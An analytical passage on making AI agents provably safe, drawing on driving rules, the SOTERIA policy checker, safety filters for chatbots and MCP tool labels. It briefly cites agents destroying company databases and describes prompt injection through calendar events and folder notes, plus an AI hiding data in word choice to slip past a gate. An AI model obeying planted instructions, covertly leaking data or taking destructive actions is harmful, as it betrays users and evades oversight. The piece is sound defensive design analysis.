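Software has no natural top speed, so a program can open a folder a millisecond after an agent confirms that nobody is using it. The same problem appears in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which turns company policies into formulas and checks an agent's actions against them. One formula lets the agent cancel an airline booking only if an earlier check showed that the passenger had not yet flown on it. The formula doesn't limit the age of that check, so the cancellation still passes if the plane leaves in between.

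Engineers can build limits into software that physics doesn't supply. A lock prevents other programs from changing a record while the agent works on it. A conditional command changes the record only if it is still the version the agent checked. Railway's 48-hour window for deleted volumes sets a minimum time before a deletion becomes permanent, and scheduling a payment for the next morning leaves an evening to cancel it. These limits serve the same purpose as a top speed in the driving rule, and designers can choose them.

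How soon advice takes effect depends on how quickly the person follows it. A child needs a minute or so to find a bowl, so the chatbot has time to correct its advice, but the correction only helps if the child is still reading.

### Whether stopping is safe

Halting a mistaken deletion saves the remaining files, and a backup can restore those already deleted. Halting a data conversion midway, like stopping a car on a level crossing, may be worse than finishing it. If half of a service's records are in the new format, neither the old program nor the new one may be able to read all of them, and the service stays down.

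Engineers can design a data migration so that an agent can stop safely at any point. They first make the service read both the old and new formats, then copy the records across, and delete the old versions only once everything works. Smaller changes may fit into one database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all.

Holding back a payment usually costs an agent's user a late fee at worst, but recovering one already sent may depend on the bank or the recipient. The agent can send a very small payment first and have someone ask the supplier whether it arrived, much as a driver edges forward at a blind junction.

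Declining to give advice is usually safe, but not when someone is describing the symptoms of a heart attack or is partway through rewiring a socket. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this point about self-driving cars. Switching off the controller in traffic is unsafe, so the car needs a backup system that brings it to a safe state. For the socket, the equivalent might be telling the user to leave the power off and call an electrician.

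### Duties that conflict

RSS can treat each vehicle separately because braking for one never breaks a duty to another. A software agent, however, can break a duty by doing nothing. For example, a customer may want a company to erase their data while the company's lawyers need it for a lawsuit. Keeping a recoverable copy satisfies the candidate rule and the lawyers, but not the customer. Similarly, an agent that finds a security flaw in a live service may have to choose between interrupting the service and leaving it exposed.

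Payments offer a clearer example. An agent sends a payment, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. Either choice could now be wrong, because resending pays the supplier twice if the first payment went through, and not resending leaves the bill unpaid if it didn't.

A payment system can remove this conflict by attaching a unique reference to each payment and ignoring repeats. The agent can then resend the payment in either state without estimating which is more likely.

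Adding warnings can make advice less clear. Bajcsy and Fisac showed OpenAI's GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explained how to make popcorn, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 listed three risks: the bowl might not be microwave-safe, steam might build up, and four minutes might be too long. A reader can manage three warnings, but if the chatbot covered every conceivable mistake, the reader might miss the warning that mattered.

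### Shared conventions

Road users share a rulebook, and drivers risk a fine or losing their licence if they ignore it. Conventions in software are looser. Many teams label their test systems "staging", but usually nothing stops someone from connecting one to live data. A folder named "temp" may contain the only copy of somebody's work, and a program may depend on a record format whose owner never promised to keep it.

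Suppliers normally give notice before they change bank accounts, so an accounts department can reasonably be suspicious of a sudden change. When an agent gives advice, the relevant conventions concern how people behave. Bajcsy and Fisac let designers choose which actions an AI system must expect from a person. The most cautious choice includes everything the person could do. A narrower one might exclude actions the person knows are harmful.

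Under the narrower bound, a chatbot could assume that an adult who has read a warning against microwaving metal will heed it. This resembles the RSS assumption that a pedestrian at a red light will wait. Such caution is a poor thing to assume of a child alone at home, as it was of the child behind the van.

### When someone chooses the hidden state

A reasonable assumption is useful because it rarely fails by chance, but it protects much less against someone who knows about it and wants it to fail.

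Suppose, with invented numbers, that one invoice in 10,000 shows a fraudster's account number. An agent that pays 100 ordinary invoices a month would receive one about every eight years. But a fraudster who discovers that the agent trusts any invoice with a familiar logo can send it one every day. The original rate no longer applies, because it described invoices that nobody had designed to deceive this agent.

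Attackers can also plant instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, and a language model can't reliably distinguish these from its user's instructions. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools, says data theft becomes possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers demonstrated the danger by hiding an instruction in a calendar event read by an agent that could run code on the user's computer.

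The same method works on other tasks. An attacker can use a note in a folder to claim that the folder's contents are obsolete, or a web page to tell an assistant that a dangerous product is safe. A wider safety margin does not help much, because the attacker can change the message until it works.

An agent facing an adversary should rely only on assumptions enforced by something outside the attacker's control. For example, it can rely on a read-only token if the server refuses every deletion attempted with that token, but not on calendar entries being free of instructions, even if they rarely contain any.

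Model Context Protocol discusses a proposal to treat a session as contaminated once the agent has read untrusted content. From then on, the software would block any action that could send data out, or ask a person to approve it. This is a worst-case rule, so it works even if attacks are rare. The disadvantage is that one web page could lead to approval prompts for the rest of the session, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when a prompt showed them one.

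### The 2024 argument about provable safety

In 2024 AI safety researchers debated whether driving shows that provable safety can work in the physical world. Supporters propose building a guarantee in layers. Engineers can prove that the core of an operating system is free of certain programming errors, and they can measure how often sensors fail. RSS includes a proof that a car with correct information will not cause a collision if it follows the rules. A small verified program can then block any neural network command that breaks those rules.

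In an early version of this argument, such cars would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Critics objected that the RSS theorem is about a toy world. Real roads are slippery, cars misread the layout of junctions, and obstacles force them out of their lanes. The critics thought the hard part was extending the theorem to real roads, which the proof does not do.

Defenders narrowed the claim to accidents the car causes, rather than all accidents it has, and made an exception for pedestrians who jump out in front of it. They added that engineers already know how to estimate the failure rates of brakes and sensors. Critics replied that people care whether someone gets hurt, and that a car could drive recklessly around pedestrians while relying on false assumptions about them.

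The defenders have the better case on following distances, because engineers can measure most of what the proof assumes about their own car. But a proof can also simply assume that no hidden child runs out, and there the critics are more convincing. Software agents' mistakes tend to come from wrong assumptions of this second kind. The agents that destroyed databases in 2026 were wrong about what a volume or an address was for, and more precise measurement would not have corrected them.

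Another objection was that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where an AI system may encounter things its designers never considered. The system would have to detect anything unfamiliar, which it can do only if its internal representation separates the new thing from familiar ones. Nobody can guarantee this separation for everything the system might encounter.

Defenders accepted this as a general point but argued that narrower guarantees are still possible. The two sides found some common ground in a new name, provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof holds only as far as its stated assumptions do. Researchers could then measure progress by how many assumptions they remove.

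This approach may suit software better than roads. A driving rule has to assume a limit on how fast children run because nobody can enforce one. An engineer who is assuming that an agent will not delete a volume can instead give it a token without permission to do so. But the engineer has to notice the assumption first, and would miss one that involves a forgotten link between a test database and a reporting service.

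### Blocking too much or proving too little

Some critics expected any provable gate either to restrict the AI system so much that it became useless or to permit actions that nobody had proved safe. Defenders replied that a gate for a car mainly has to limit speed, using a simple formula.

Text is harder to check. A gate that can check only plain English will miss a message in another encoding. It could reject everything it can't interpret, but an AI system can also hide information in its choice of ordinary words. One suggestion in the debate was that a gate might limit such leaks to about one bit per sentence. A thousand sentences could then carry 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a password but far too little for a customer database.

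He and colleagues provide some measurements of what a gate costs. Their system works in three stages:

1. A language model turns written policies and descriptions of tools into formulas, and people check the results.
2. The agent writes a plan with branches for different outcomes. An automatic prover checks that every step meets its tool's conditions, that the plan can't get stuck and that no branch breaks a policy. If the plan fails, the agent revises it.
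3. While the agent works, a monitor checks each action and blocks violations. The plan shows the agent another way to continue.

Checking the whole plan helps with tasks that are dangerous to leave half done. A monitor that checks only the next action can stop an agent from starting a conversion without a backup, but it can't ensure that the agent later finishes the conversion or restores the data. The prover can require every successful branch of the plan to include one of those two steps.

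The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four older models in the test.

| Tasks | Completed with no guardrail | Completed with no guardrail and no violation | Completed with SOTERIA, always without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| Shop orders (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal commands (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

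The agent finished far more of the airline and shop tasks with the gate, because having a checked plan helped it. On the file tasks, Opus completed 13 without a guardrail and eight with SOTERIA. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer with SOTERIA, while the other two models completed as many as before or slightly more. Opus broke at least one rule in eight of the 13 tasks it completed without a guardrail, but the rules included precautions that some users might be happy to skip, such as reading a file back after writing it.

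The planning also raised the average cost of an airline task for Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The file tasks needed only one plan each, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

The record of no violations is weaker evidence about hidden state. The researchers counted violations against their own formulas, some of which they corrected or added while auditing the results. Their proofs also assume that the tool descriptions are accurate. The monitor compares each result with the description and aborts the task if the two don't match, but it can do this only after the tool has run. If a description wrongly indicated that a deletion affected only the test system, the monitor would detect the error after the live data had been deleted.

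### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a general version of this approach, in which a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The candidate rule fits this scheme well. The world model would contain the possible states and permitted assumptions, the specification would define serious harm, and the verifier would check that a halt or an undo works in time.

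Under the proposal, the model can include its own uncertainty, which is meant to address the objection that the world is too complicated to model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that comes to about 90% over 1,000 actions. Anyone relying on this bound still has to justify the error rate.

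The proposal also argues that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is plausible for deliberate plans but doesn't apply to accidents. The PocketOS agent didn't need an accurate model of the company's systems to delete the company's data, and a better model might have prevented the deletion.

A stronger answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge them. Designers can also monitor the assumptions while the system runs and switch to a backup when one fails.

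Advice is the hardest of the four tasks to specify because whether it is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it. Designers could instead prohibit advice that the AI system believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests partly simplifying the problem by giving the model a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the advice to be safe for all of them.

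### A safety filter for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac develop this idea in more detail. They borrow the safety filter from control engineering, where it serves much the same purpose as a shield. It has three parts: a fallback policy designed only to avoid disaster, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and a scheme that replaces the action if the fallback would fail. The monitor predicts what would happen if the person responded in the worst way the designers' bound allows.

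A chatbot that always followed the fallback policy would be safe but too cautious to help anyone. The filter therefore intervenes only when the chatbot's next message would leave no safe way out. In the microwave example, it would let the conversation continue and change only the instruction about the bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac's main theorem covers any chatbot and any human behaviour within the bound. If the conversation starts in a state that passes the monitor, and the monitor predicts correctly, the conversation never enters a state that the AI system counts as a failure. But the system judges failure from its own information, and Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the psychological harm that a racist remark does to a user. The theorem could therefore hold throughout a conversation that harmed the user.

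The formula for an ideal filter also averages over what the AI system might observe next. Suppose two observations are equally likely, one leaving a safety margin of 3 and the other a margin of −1, where a negative margin means that the system can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. The average is 1, so the filter allows the action, although a strict worst-case rule would block it.

Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned models to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare disasters would remain possible. Even so, filtering may suit advice better than many other tasks, because adding "microwave-safe" has almost no downside. The candidate rule has a greater downside when every possible wording carries some risk, as with advice about medicines for a patient whose history the chatbot doesn't know.

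### Lists of permitted assumptions

Developers of automated vehicles can use IEEE 2846, which lists the movements of other road users that they must assume have limits. The nearest equivalent for agents is a set of four labels added to the Model Context Protocol in March 2025. The labels describe a tool, such as a command that deletes a file, and each has a default value that applies if the tool's supplier omits the label.

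| Question about the tool | Assumption if there is no label |
|---|---|
| Does it only read? | No, it may change things |
| Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| Is it safe to repeat the same request? | No |
| Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

IEEE 2846 names the assumptions but leaves their values open, whereas these defaults set the most cautious answer to each question. Many suppliers omit the labels, and the programs that run agents vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A malicious supplier can also falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of Model Context Protocol's documentation for programmers, therefore warns against basing any decision about a tool on labels from an untrusted server.

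Even accurate labels would leave out most of the unobserved state. They can show that a tool deletes things, but not whether a particular volume holds live data, who depends on it or where the backups are. As of March 2026, there were five proposals for further labels and related features, on topics such as secrets, trust and unsafe output. A working group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies was forming to consider them.

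The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), run by the US standards agency NIST, supports voluntary industry standards, open protocols, and research into security and how agents prove their identity. In February 2026, NIST promised guidelines in the coming months. The programme as announced covers agents' identity and security, but not what an agent may assume about systems it has not inspected.

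Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to the vehicle standards in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Each agent would have an operational design domain, as a self-driving car does, which would include who has authorised the agent and which privacy rules apply. The first layer of checks would compare the agent's plan with the user's wishes and the relevant policies. The second would confirm that the agent is inside its domain, and limit which tools it can use and how long it can work before a checkpoint. The third would supervise the agent's actions. Outside its domain, the agent would have to restrict its plan or hand over to a person.

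Engineers could combine each layer's probability of working into a guarantee for the whole system. If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, all three work at the same time at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues admit that estimating these probabilities is an unsolved problem, because an agent's successive actions are not independent. Conditions also change after deployment, and several agents may affect one another.

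For the four tasks considered here, a list in the style of IEEE 2846 might look like this:

| Action | Facts about which a developer must state an assumption |
|---|---|
| Deleting files | Their real location, who else uses them, where the copies are, how soon someone would notice the loss |
| Converting a live service | Which programs connect and how often, whether both formats work, how long the service can stay halted |
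| Sending money | Who controls the account, how long the payer can cancel or recover the payment |
| Giving advice | Who is asking, what they have to hand, what they might do before asking again |

Such a list would leave open what values to assume. A developer could comply by assuming that any program that matters connects at least once a week, and the agent would then break a service that runs once a month. But because the assumption would be in writing, the owner of the monthly service could object before the agent started work.
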